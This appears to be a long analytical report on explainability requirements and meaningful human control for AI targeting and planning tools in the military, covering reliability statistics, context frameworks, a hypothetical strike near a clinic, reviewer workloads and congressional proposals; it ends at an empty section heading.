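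The trade-off between accuracy and explainability can arise when developers replace a complex model with one simple enough for people to follow. They can instead calculate a saliency map after the model has produced its output, which doesn't change the model or its accuracy. The map takes extra time to compute and read, however, and it may not reflect how the model actually reached its output.

Even then, the loss may be small or absent. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short set of rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

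This is evidence against a general trade-off, but it doesn't settle the military cases. Maintenance records and tables of sensor readings resemble Rudin's structured data, so a force could build a simple model and compare it with the opaque one before accepting the latter. Neural networks have a clearer advantage with raw drone footage, where a single pixel has little meaning.

The comparison should also include the person who reviews the output, because testing the software alone can't show which model will lead to more correct decisions. An opaque model might be right in 95 cases out of 100, with a reviewer who catches none of its errors. A simpler model might be right in 93 cases, with a reviewer who catches four of the seven errors and wrongly rejects one sound output. The simpler model and its reviewer would then reach the right decision 96 times. If the reviewer caught only two errors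 and still rejected one sound output, they would be right 94 times, and the opaque model would be better.

### A system that is right 95 times in 100

Suppose an image system gives the right answer in 95 of 100 trials. A commander can expect about five in every 100 outputs to be wrong under similar conditions, but can't tell from the test score whether today's output is one of them. The duty to verify applies to the particular target, so a good average doesn't satisfy it.

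Wood partly replies in *Reliability Standards*, where he argues that a single overall score gives too little information because reliability depends on the place, the task and the user. A rifle may work well in a temperate forest but jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps it clean will have fewer problems than a beginner.

The image system's trials might divide in a similar way. Suppose it gave 79 right answers in 80 trials in clear conditions, and 16 in 20 trials with glare from snow. The total is still 95, but the error rate is one in 80 in clear conditions and about one in five with glare. A handler who knows this can send every output affected by glare for further checking, which would cover four of the five errors.

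This knowledge also helps when conditions change. If a winter campaign reversed the proportions, so that 80 of every 100 images had glare, about 16 outputs in 100 would be wrong, but a commander who knew only the original score would still expect 5.

But the handler can't identify the one error made in clear conditions, and someone still has to separate the four wrong outputs from the 16 right ones among the images with glare. Staff with experience of the system know which outputs to check first, though they still need the underlying evidence to check them. Wood's position is therefore more useful as a guide to what to verify than as a replacement for verification.

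Cautious settings would make mistaken attacks rarer, because more of the five errors would be military targets that the system had overlooked. But they would not help the commander judge whether today's recommendation is a mistake.

The test may also mislead. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would, by luck, score 95 or better in about six of every hundred such tests. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that designing rigorous tests should be a focus of work on the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its author suspects that many weapons using machine learning would fail, and that companies and armed forces would then press for lower standards. If so, the case for relying on tested systems could fail to apply to many of the systems that forces want to use.

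### What happens when the model changes

A dog's habits usually change slowly, but developers can replace an AI model overnight. The new version may correct old mistakes and make different ones, so some of what the operator learned from the old version no longer applies.

Suppose a system produces 20 outputs a day and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, or about once a day. If a handler needs to see 30 mistakes to recognise a pattern, learning it takes about a month. If the system is updated every two weeks, each update would arrive before the handler had learned the pattern. This also assumes that someone discovers every mistake. A dog handler can see the dog run the wrong way, but targeting staff may not learn for months, if at all, that a warehouse held furniture.

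Wood doesn't deal with frequent updates directly, but he argues that handlers should take part in retraining and have a say in it. They could then test each new version before accepting it, and developers could show them which answers had changed on a fixed set of examples. That would keep handlers somewhat familiar with the model, but it would slow updates. It could also leave them choosing between an old model with a known fault and a new one they don't yet understand.

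The dog comparison is weakest when a force uses a general model that a company trains for many customers. The operator may have no access to the model's training and no say over changes to it. By Wood's own standard, the operator would then be a user of the system rather than a handler.

### From weapons to planning tools

Many of Wood's examples are weapons with a limited task. Their users can test them repeatedly and recognise many failures, such as a missile that hits the wrong transmitter. But Wood and colleagues warn that software that recommends people or buildings for attack may let people offload the decision about who might live or die, even when a human formally approves the target.

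Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* separates "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. He argues that even a weapon operating without supervision can extend its user's will if people have already set the limits on its use, such as when an officer sends one into a purely military trench system for a fixed period. If a targeting tool does most of the choosing and leaves a person only the final click, that person might have less influence over the target than the officer who set the weapon's limits.

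Planning tools differ even more from the weapons in Wood's argument, because predictability is less useful for judging them. A staff may want software because it suggests something they hadn't thought of. DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020, used AI to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in war games, in order to find strategies that human commanders might miss. Wood and colleagues observe that systems which learn through millions of simulated games can be unpredictable and unexplainable, and that this is part of their appeal as well as a danger.

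Suppose such a system recommends sending supplies along an unguarded coast road. It might have found a real weakness in the enemy's defences, or it might be exploiting a simulation in which trucks never run out of fuel. An experienced operator may know that the software tends to exploit gaps in the rules, and rightly be suspicious. But the staff still need to know what this plan assumes about fuel, because they can't run the campaign many times in the real world to find out how often the recommendation works.

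## The case that requirements should differ by level, role and time

Staff may have days to find out what a supply plan assumes about fuel, while someone supervising an uncrewed vehicle may have seconds to decide whether to stop it. Requiring the same explanation for both would probably give the staff too little information or the operator too much.

In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that a principle such as NATO's "Explainability and Traceability" needs different content in different settings. Meerveld is a lieutenant colonel in the Royal Netherlands Air Force, and Lindelauf is a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. They wrote the paper for GC REAIM, the global commission that the Dutch government launched. The views are their own, but the commission's final report also called for context-specific approaches.

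### Under water and in orbit

Meerveld and Lindelauf's main example compares underwater vehicles with satellites. An underwater vehicle works among shifting currents, changing salinity and noise from ships and marine life. Its sensors often get only a poor signal from a threat, so its software classifies objects by probability, and the vehicle may have to avoid a mine in real time. A mistake can lead to deaths, the loss of a vessel or the escalation of a conflict. Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore want fail-safe mechanisms, and they want operators to have confidence levels and help reading uncertain results.

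Satellites move along fairly predictable paths, and decisions about avoiding a collision usually take hours or days. An error could destroy a satellite and leave debris that endangers others for a long time. Because staff can review the calculations before and after a manoeuvre, Meerveld and Lindelauf put more weight on traceable calculations, detailed audits and validated models for these decisions.

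The contrast between sea and space is useful, but it depends more on the time available and the quality of the data than on the domain. A force that set its requirements by domain alone would therefore sometimes set the wrong ones. A vehicle that maps the seabed in peacetime may deliver its results at the end of the week, and analysts could audit them as slowly as they would audit any satellite manoeuvre. A satellite that detects a missile launch gives its users only minutes. Even a collision warning involves probability, because nobody knows exactly where every piece of debris is.

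### Seventy-five contexts

Meerveld and Lindelauf don't rely on the domain alone. Their Military AI Responsibility Contextualization framework describes a setting along three dimensions:

- The domain is land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- The type of operation is offensive or defensive, and either kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic. Service and support operations are a fifth type.
- The phase of conflict is peace, high-intensity warfare or the "grey zone" of hostile acts that fall short of war.

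The framework's five domains, five types of operation and three phases make 75 contexts. Officers, engineers and lawyers can use it to work out what a principle requires in a particular context, but it does not prescribe an explanation for each one. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), the peer-reviewed version, describes the underlying problem as "normative uncertainty", meaning that developers and operators can't tell what responsible use involves in a specific operation. Meerveld and Lindelauf accept that many missions span more than one context, and they suggest combining contexts in those cases.

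One of Meerveld and Lindelauf's cases is software that defends an electricity grid against intruders in the grey zone. The software may have to isolate a machine before anyone can review the action, so they would move human oversight to earlier decisions about how the software behaves and what limits it has. The people responsible need to know what triggers the software and whether it could cut off power to civilians while blocking an attack. Civilian agencies also need information because the setting is politically sensitive.

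The framework has no dimension for the person who receives the explanation, the level of command or the time available. This is an odd gap, since Meerveld and Lindelauf criticise other approaches for overlooking the needs of different user groups. In a drone strike on a truck during a major war, the sensor operator, the commander, the legal adviser and the campaign planner have different decisions to make, but the framework places them all in the same context, one of its 75 (air, offensive kinetic, high-intensity warfare).

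Adding the three levels of war would produce 225 contexts, and adding six types of recipient would produce 1,350. No force will write a separate set of requirements for each, so someone has to decide which differences matter most.

In *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve specialists, only one of them from the military, and asked each to compare eight systems, including a car, a Reaper drone and a munition that hunts for radars. The specialists saw some of the systems as alike but gave very different reasons. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, which compares individual systems attributed to the two countries, relates human control to each system's function, tempo and scale. Van Diggelen and colleagues' framework does not include tempo or scale, yet these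 largely determine how many outputs a person must check and how quickly.

### Who receives the explanation

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) lists six types of recipient of explanations: people who create the system, operate it, make decisions with its outputs, live with the consequences of those decisions, appear in its training data, or examine it afterwards. In a strike, the commander makes the decision, and civilians near the target live with the consequences.

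Preece and Cerutti propose putting several layers of explanation into one package, from which each recipient can take what they need. One layer links the explanation to what happened inside the model. Another relates the input to the output in terms a person can understand. A third refers to policy and gives the recipient grounds for confidence in the system, for instance by showing that other interpretations were considered.

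In one example, software monitoring security cameras in a public marketplace detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then retrieves recent sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and a person with local knowledge recognises the scene as a harmless dance.

A saliency map of the video would have marked the dancers' movements. It could have faithfully explained why the model detected violence, but it might also have made a commander more confident in a dangerous mistake. The commander needed the sound recording and someone who knew the dance.

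*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on defence and security, argues that explanations should also vary with the component of the system. The marketplace case supports this, since an analyst would need different information to find the fault in each component. The video detector might never have seen the dance, while the software that combines sound and pictures might have matched the wrong recording.

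### Source, depth and scope

Even when developers know who will receive an explanation, they still need to specify what information the system must supply. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) offers three dimensions for doing so. A buyer could use them to compare what a task needs with what a technique can provide. The paper cites nothing later than 2018, so its remarks about current techniques are dated, but the dimensions don't depend on those remarks.

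*Source* is where the information in an explanation comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate program that has access only to the decision-making system's inputs and outputs. Many explanations fall between these extremes. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell the difference, so developers would have to label their explanations.

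*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers the features of the current case. A saliency map shows which features mattered, and a decision tree can also show how they mattered. A model explanation goes back to the training data and background knowledge. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map might highlight the turtle's shell, but the people in charge would also want to know how training led to the mistake, which could help them predict where else the system will go wrong and work out how to fix it.

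*Scope* is whether an explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches people how the system behaves in general. Similar past cases and counterfactual explanations can both be used for teaching. Wood's handlers would need a lot of this teaching before a mission, while a commander deciding on one strike mainly needs a justification.

The right combination depends on the task. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot takes a surprising route, a plausible explanation may be enough even if it isn't true, because the aim is to help the user understand and feel comfortable with the robot. Investigators need the true reason, and they may also need to know how training produced it. A commander has less time than an investigator but can't rely on a merely plausible explanation either, because the duty to verify a target concerns facts.

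A true explanation can still be useless, as a printout of every weight in a neural network would be. Decision trees can have a similar problem. Suppose a truck is a missile launcher whenever its mast is longer than its bed. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate this simple rule with many smaller ones, such as "mast over six metres and bed under six metres", and the result may be as hard to understand as the network.

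### What military users ask for

A few research teams have asked military and security staff what they want from explanations. Their studies are small and concern analysis or rescue work more than decisions to use force.

For *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (2024), Haque, Lapadula and colleagues worked in Boston with watchstanders, the staff who respond to distress calls. The watchstanders' favourite idea was automatic data entry. Some storyboards showed AI doing such tasks well, and others showed it doing them badly. The watchstanders' worries included callers' privacy, the time they might spend correcting the software, and liability if it failed.

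The researchers then made mock-ups that suggested entries for a form and showed which parts of the call each entry came from. They underlined doubtful transcription, such as "no, ours" where the caller had said "no oars". The watchstanders liked being able to check suggestions against the transcript, but asked the team to remove it while a call was in progress because it could distract or bias them. This is good evidence that users care about timing. The team had not yet built working software to test, so it is unknown whether either feature leads to better decisions.

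Intelligence analysts also wanted information they could check. For *SmartBook* (2023), a system that drafts situation reports, researchers interviewed ten analysts with government and military experience. The analysts had much the same reasons for trusting AI as for trusting people: dependable information, transparent reasoning and verifiable facts. They did not hold AI to a higher standard than human colleagues.

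People may like explanations that don't help them. *Explainable agency* (2024) reports a study in which online workers and five industry experts with a defence background compared simple and complex explanations of predictions. They rated whether the explanations were satisfying, complete, trustworthy and detailed enough, but a false explanation could score well on all of these.

Giving users control over explanations has risks too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, cites earlier research on how hard it is to find out what users need. Users need different types of explanation and want to control when explanations appear, and too much information can overwhelm them. A vehicle operator might reasonably turn explanations off during a busy hour and then miss an important warning.

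### Requirements for four military uses

The table lists what explanations need to provide in four uses of AI. Cells in italics are inferences from the legal duties, the user studies and the nature of the decision, and the others come from the source cited in each.

| Use | Recipient | Time available | Content | Question about civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicles | The operator, in Meerveld and Lindelauf | Real time for underwater vehicles, in Meerveld and Lindelauf | Confidence levels and help with uncertain data, in Meerveld and Lindelauf | *Could the next move endanger people whom the sensors have missed?* |
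| Targeting | Those who plan or decide on the attack, under Additional Protocol I | *Minutes for a fleeting target, days for a planned one* | The factual and legal reasoning, if the system has assessed proportionality, according to Sari and Evans | Is the target lawful, and would the expected harm be excessive, under Additional Protocol I? |
| Operational planning | Planners, in the US joint doctrine of 2018 | *Hours to weeks* | The reasoning that links a target to the intended effect, in the same doctrine | *How much harm would the plan's priorities cause across all its strikes?* |
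| Strategic planning | *Senior commanders and political leaders* | *Days to months* | *The assumptions about the enemy's response, and anything important the model leaves out* | *What would happen to civilians if those assumptions were wrong?* |

Half of the 16 cells are inferences, including the whole strategic row. The targeting row has the best support because the law defines what an attacker must decide. The times are mostly estimates and vary widely within each row. For example, a campaign staff reacting to a sudden enemy advance may have less time than a commander approving a strike on a building that analysts have watched for a month.

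The vehicle row can also draw on a three-level model of transparency covering a machine's plan, its reasoning and the results it predicts. But more information isn't always better. Meerveld and Lindelauf note that drone swarms already place very high mental demands on their operators. Someone supervising 20 drones can't read 20 explanations at once, and may need only a warning about the one drone whose sensors disagree.

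### A truck beside a clinic

A hypothetical case shows how these needs differ. A drone photographs a truck parked beside a clinic. Image-recognition software labels the truck a missile launcher, with a score of 0.8 for that label and 0.2 for a drilling truck. A drilling truck can look similar because it carries a long mast folded over its bed.

The operator has two minutes before passing the detection on. A saliency map would mark the mast, which both types of truck have, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. Knowing that the picture came from an ordinary camera would help more, since another sensor might show whether the mast is a closed tube or an open frame. The picture is also 40 minutes old, so the truck may have moved. The rival label, a drilling truck, gives the operator specific things to look for, such as pipes on the ground or a water tank.

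The meaning of the score depends on how common launchers are in the district. Suppose developers trained and calibrated the software on equal numbers of launchers and drilling trucks. A score of 0.8 then means odds of four to one that the truck is a launcher. But if this district has ten drilling trucks for every launcher, the odds fall to four to ten, a probability of about 29 per cent. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the operator needs a model explanation, because the problem lies in the training data, not the picture. An intelligence officer could do this calculation before the mission and warn the operator that launcher labels are unreliable in this district.

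The commander and the legal adviser need this evidence too, but they also need to know about civilians and alternatives. The software counted three people near the truck, but it did not count anyone indoors, and the clinic opened 20 minutes after the drone took the picture, so there could now be many more. Even if the truck is a launcher, parking it there does not by itself make the clinic a lawful target.

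The commander might be able to wait until the truck drives away, or use a smaller weapon. Whether either option is sensible depends on how soon the launcher could fire and at what target, so the staff need to know whether the software compared these options or only ranked munitions for an immediate strike.

A campaign planner may never see this particular truck, but needs to know why the software's list ranks launchers above bridges and depots. Perhaps it does so because the launchers threaten the port where most of the force's supplies arrive. If the force has since switched to another port, the ranking is out of date, and commanders may be accepting risks to civilians for little military gain.

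The planner can also see harm that builds up over many strikes. If the plan is to attack 50 trucks and one in ten is really a drilling truck, about five strikes will destroy equipment that people need for water. Each commander might approve a single strike with reasonable confidence and never notice the total.

Strategic leaders decide whether to fight a campaign against launchers at all. Suppose a simulation gives the campaign a 70 per cent chance of success because it assumes that the enemy will stop firing after losing half of its launchers. The enemy might instead hide the rest among houses, schools and clinics, which would make every later targeting decision more dangerous for civilians. Leaders who see only the 70 per cent figure have no reason to ask about this. If they are also shown the assumption, they can ask how the enemy behaved in earlier wars and how the forecast changes if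 the assumption is wrong.

These people need different information, but they also rely on information from each other. If the operator reports "launcher, 80 per cent" and leaves out the rival label, the commander won't know to ask about drilling trucks. After the strike, a database may record one launcher destroyed, and planners may use that figure in their next forecast. Preece and Cerutti's layered package could prevent some of this if each recipient could also open the layers meant for others. The package would also leave a record for investigators.

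### Could tailoring excuse thin explanations?

People often have the least time to read an explanation when they are about to use force. If requirements shrink with the time available, the commander deciding about the truck could receive less explanation than the engineers planning a satellite manoeuvre. Forces also have a good deal of control over their own pace, so one could speed up its targeting and then use that speed to justify shorter explanations.

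Meerveld and Lindelauf accept that people can't oversee every action in cyber defence, and rely more on oversight of the software's design. That may be reasonable for software that isolates a computer, but a force could make the same argument about software that nominates a hundred targets a day.

Official policy may not prevent this. British policy, as van Diggelen and colleagues quote it, refers to "the appropriate form of human involvement required for any given application or context". A ministry could cite that phrase to demand either more human involvement or less. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, have also argued for using AI to improve military planning. Their support for AI is a reason to involve other people in applying the framework, though it doesn't make the framework wrong.

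The underwater example points to a stricter form of tailoring. Time is short and mistakes are serious, so Meerveld and Lindelauf ask for confidence levels and fail-safe mechanisms rather than lowering their requirements. On this approach, a short deadline can justify a shorter display, but serious consequences call for additional safeguards. The law is partly similar, since a patrol under fire may check less than a headquarters but must still give people the benefit of the doubt.

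A force could also set a minimum that applies in every context where an output might lead to an attack. The person deciding would receive the source and age of the evidence, the main rival interpretation and what the force knows about civilians nearby. For the truck, this might read: "Drone camera, 40 minutes old. Possible drilling truck. Clinic open, number inside unknown." A commander can read that in ten seconds. The level, role and time available would determine what else to provide.

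If some of this information were missing, the commander would normally have to get another look or hold fire. But if the launcher is about to fire at a town, more civilians could die from waiting than from a strike. A commander might then have good reason to act on weaker evidence, and the minimum would at least make clear that the evidence was weak.

The requirements depend heavily on who sets them. Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend structured discussions among military operators, planners, technologists, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, who would record their conclusions in an online repository and could revise the requirements as they learned more. But the proposal gives nobody outside the force the power to reject a requirement as too weak, and it does not mention the civilians who live where the force operates.

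Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, would have an independent ethics board, with members from several groups, turn general principles into specific requirements for each step of a system's life. The board would also set criteria for balancing the principles when they conflict. The paper uses the British defence ministry's principles as an example. Such a board could refuse to accept speed as an excuse for a thin explanation if it had access to classified systems and the ministry followed its decisions.

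Evidence of past failures could also expose requirements that are too weak. Meerveld and Lindelauf propose a database of military AI incidents, with categories ranging from minor sensor errors to lethal malfunctions. A force could use it to see whether strikes with short explanations hit the wrong target more often. The comparison would be difficult, because hurried strikes would probably go wrong more often whatever the length of their explanations. The database would also omit mistakes that forces did not discover or report. Meerveld and Lindelauf suggest mandatory reporting like that in the European Union's AI Act, but that law does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

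## The case that explanations cannot secure human control at high speed

A commander can read a short note about a truck beside a clinic in ten seconds, but acting on it takes longer, because someone has to find out how many people are in the clinic or get a new image. If the next target nomination is already waiting, the commander may approve the strike without doing either. Sceptics argue that a person who works like this all day does not control the system, however clear each note is.

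### Approval and control

Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports her concern that the human role could shrink to an "approval button". In her view, people need time, information and the ability to challenge a recommendation. An explanation can supply information, but it can't give a reviewer the time to check it or the authority to refuse.

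Amanda Klasing testified for Amnesty International USA, and the hearing record includes a declaration her organisation had signed in June, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The signatories, more than 200 groups and advocates according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), deny that a "human in the loop" can currently prevent the harm they fear. They worry about malfunctions, but they also object to turning the decision to kill into a choice to accept or reject recommendations, and a more accurate explanation would not change that.

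Nadibaidze and colleagues make the same point more cautiously, arguing that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when the software may weaken it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI*. He did not directly answer a senator who asked whether there would always be a human in the loop. Even if his statement is accurate, it doesn't refute Mysyshyn's argument, because a person can make every decision in a hurry and with poor information.

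One test of whether a reviewer controls an attack or only approves it is whether they would have decided differently if the target had been wrong. A reviewer who would approve attacks on both an ammunition store and a furniture depot after the same quick look does not control which one the force attacks.

### What ten reviewers can check in a day

Suppose ten reviewers work eight hours each without a break. Together they have 4,800 minutes.

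If the software produces 100 nominations, each gets 48 minutes. The reviewer of the suspected ammunition warehouse can read why the model flagged it, open the images, compare their dates and ask an analyst whether a furniture company rents the building. If a counterfactual explanation shows that the model would not have flagged the warehouse without the trucks at night, the reviewer knows to spend the next half hour investigating the trucks.

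If the software produces 1,000 nominations, each gets 4.8 minutes. The reviewer might take one minute to read the explanation, two to look at the images and one to check the no-strike list, which leaves less than a minute to decide. The explanation could still warn, for example, that the images are three weeks old. But the reviewer couldn't get newer ones in the time left, and would have to reject the target or approve it with the doubt unresolved. The warning may not help much if reviewers aren't free to reject many targets, for example because their superiors expect 900 approvals by evening.

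Explanations could also help the team choose which nominations to check fully. Suppose a full check takes 40 minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one, and 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. The team can fully check 120. If it picks them at random, it will find about 12 of the wrong targets. The force will attack the other 88 or so if it attacks everything that nobody has rejected.

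Now suppose the reviewers spend a minute on each explanation before choosing which nominations to check fully. That uses 1,000 minutes and leaves time for 95 full checks. If the explanations are good enough that 50 of those 95 are wrong targets, the team stops 50 mistakes, compared with 12 under random selection. Explanations that good would help a lot even at this speed, but 50 wrong targets would still go through. The team could fully check every nomination if there were only 100.

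Dan Summers makes a similar calculation in an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online defence publication. He calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a figure commentators widely cite for the recent war between the United States and Iran, would leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is correct if one person handles every decision in turn, but ten people working in parallel around the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each.

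A force could therefore answer part of the objection by hiring more reviewers. Fully checking 1,000 nominations would take 84 reviewers eight hours. A large military could probably find that many, though they would need to know the area and the law. But more reviewers would not reveal harm that builds up across strikes, such as three attacks that together cut off every road to a hospital.

Summers also describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. Explanations usually cover the nominations on the screen. If the software never proposed watching the warehouse for another day, even a perfect explanation of why it recommended a strike might not mention that option. A reviewer may think of it anyway in 48 minutes, but probably not in under five.

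High speed does not always rule out human control. Summers's closest comparison is automated air defences, which can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Those people can take months to decide what the system may shoot at. This works because an incoming missile is fairly easy to define by its speed and heading, but nobody has a comparable definition of a building that holds ammunition.

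### Explanations for decisions already made

Another objection is that explanations may do harm by making a hurried decision look careful. The joint statement from Amnesty International warns that targeting systems may hide crimes behind "a veneer of perceived algorithmic objectivity". That warning is about the systems' outputs, but the same worry applies to explanations, perhaps with more force, because a paragraph of reasons looks more like deliberation than a score does.

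Suppose a commander approves the warehouse strike because headquarters wants fifty strikes by morning. The software notes in the file that truck traffic and roof heat are consistent with ammunition storage. This explanation may accurately describe what the model computed, but it played no part in the commander's decision. A lawyer or an allied government reading the file later would probably mistake it for the commander's reason.

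Long before AI, staff officers could write justifications after the event, but each one took time. A thousand detailed justifications were therefore at least a sign that people had spent many hours on the files. Software can produce a thousand in minutes, so their existence is not evidence that anyone considered the targets.

A force could test whether its explanations affect decisions by recording how long reviewers keep each one open and how often they reject a nomination after reading it. It could also plant 20 nominations that it knows to be false and count how many the reviewers catch. The joint statement includes no such figures, so the claim that explanations lend unearned legitimacy is plausible but still needs evidence.

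Removing explanations would also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Summers points to the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. He argues that opaque software prevents forces from learning from mistakes in this way. A record would help investigators more if it separated the model's explanation from the commander's own reasons and showed when the commander read the explanation. It could also reveal that a reviewer had approved a strike after four seconds.

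### Slowing down, reserving judgements or prohibiting uses

People who agree that fast approval is not control disagree about what to do about it.

Mysyshyn's emphasis on time suggests slowing the process. A force could limit nominations to the number its staff can check, which would be 120 a day for the ten reviewers above. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend guidance and training that help people assess outputs critically, and international rules or standards to strengthen the human role. Training might help reviewers use their time better, but it won't give them 40 minutes per nomination instead of five. Slowing the process also has limits, because automation bias can lead even reviewers with plenty of time to accept a wrong answer.

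Summers thinks Western forces can't use AI at full speed and keep their present form of oversight. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people must keep, before forces fully integrate the systems. They could start from British targeting doctrine, in which the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and the policy adviser considers whether it should.

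Summers illustrates the difference with an enemy commander in a compound. The force has identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But the compound is near an important cultural site, and the commander is in secret talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire. A strike would almost certainly end the talks. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination. Summers argues that no algorithm can resolve this, and that a person must weigh the options and answer for the result. An explanation could describe the evidence against the commander perfectly without settling whether to strike.

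Several proposals in Congress would reserve the final decision for people, but they may not satisfy the sceptics. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A Senate committee has also adopted a measure to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A reviewer with 4.8 minutes and an approval button might satisfy either requirement, depending on how the Pentagon interprets it.

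A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior defence leaders to approve the use of AI for lethal targeting and notify Congress, according to Responsible Statecraft. People would therefore make a decision before the system is used, when they have time to study its record. They would not be judging any particular target.

Others want to stop the use of AI in targeting, at least for now. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have adequate rules and guarantees. That wording may still allow software that only checks a target chosen by people. The joint statement asks states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting altogether, which seems to exclude such software too. But its signatories qualify their argument with phrases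 such as "at present", which leaves open whether better systems could change their minds.

The signatories' main recent evidence is the pace of the attacks on Iran, where the United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. They acknowledge that AI's precise role in those attacks remains unclear. The figure gives good reason to ask how anyone reviewed so many targets, but it doesn't show how many civilians died because someone approved a bad recommendation too quickly.

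### When delay costs lives

The military reply starts from the point that waiting can be dangerous, as when the launcher is about to fire at a town. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth includes "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives the United States an advantage. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy depends on that advantage. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates tighter policy, grants in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for AI in military systems, including decision support, because it can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

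This is a strong argument for quick decisions about some targets. If 50 of the 1,000 nominations are launchers that may soon fire or move, staff should review those 50 immediately. But the danger from launchers doesn't justify spending only five minutes each on the other 950, which are depots, bridges and offices that will still be there tomorrow. Haste can also lead to deaths, as in the compound case, where a strike that ends ceasefire talks may prolong the war.

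Faster review may not even lead to faster strikes. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an Israeli colonel who suggested that AI had helped his army assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. A force with such a backlog could spend longer reviewing each nominated target without delaying any strikes, as long as it reviewed the urgent ones first.

Officers could answer that a faster campaign ends sooner and so kills fewer people overall. That may be true of some wars, but to support it they would need to show that the additional strikes shortened the fighting, not just count the targets destroyed.

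### Using AI to check AI

The more ambitious reply is that AI can speed up checking as well as nomination. Summers suggests software that finds relevant precedents, warns about allies' concerns and acts as a "live red team", continually looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. He thinks this could make oversight better than unaided human review.

Suppose a checking model examines the 1,000 nominations and sends 100 to the ten reviewers, who again have 48 minutes for each nomination. If those 100 include 80 of the 100 wrong targets, and the reviewers catch all 80, only 20 wrong targets go through, compared with 50 when the reviewers used explanations to choose what to check. Civilians would be safer with the checking model, even though no person had examined the other 900 nominations.

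The two sides disagree most deeply on this point. Someone who mainly wants to reduce civilian deaths should welcome the checking model if it works this well. The signatories of the joint statement would still object, because they think a decision to kill is so morally serious that people must not hand it over to a machine. Summers expects that redesigned oversight will almost certainly require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with today.

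The benefit also depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If developers trained both on images with hardly any furniture depots, the checker might send the reviewers only 20 of the wrong targets. The other 80 would go through, which is worse than relying on the explanations alone. The checker is also limited to objections its data supports. If only a handful of diplomats know about the ceasefire talks, its output probably won't include them.

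Ordinary model tests may not reveal how well such a system would work in a headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that these tests indicate little about hierarchical settings where people work under time pressure, and don't adequately measure over-reliance or the gradual loss of human skill. The article adds that developers optimise many language models for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to the models. A reviewer might therefore stop looking for problems when the checker raises no objections.

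Too many objections would also be a problem, because reviewers would have little time for each. If the checker objected to 400 nominations, the reviewers would have 12 minutes for each one. Summers concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, though he treats this as a problem for designers to solve.

Even with a good checking tool, the force still has to decide how to use the time saved. If the tool cuts a full check from 40 minutes to 20, ten reviewers can check 240 targets a day instead of 120, or they can keep to 120 and spend the other 20 minutes on each target looking for evidence the software missed.

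## Do explanations help people supervise autonomous vehicles?

To test whether explanations help people check a machine's advice, researchers have had participants manage simulated uncrewed vehicles. In a typical experiment, software recommends a vehicle or plan for each mission, and the participant accepts it or chooses another. To rely on the software appropriately, participants must both accept good advice and reject bad advice. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often participants do each.

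### Three levels of transparency

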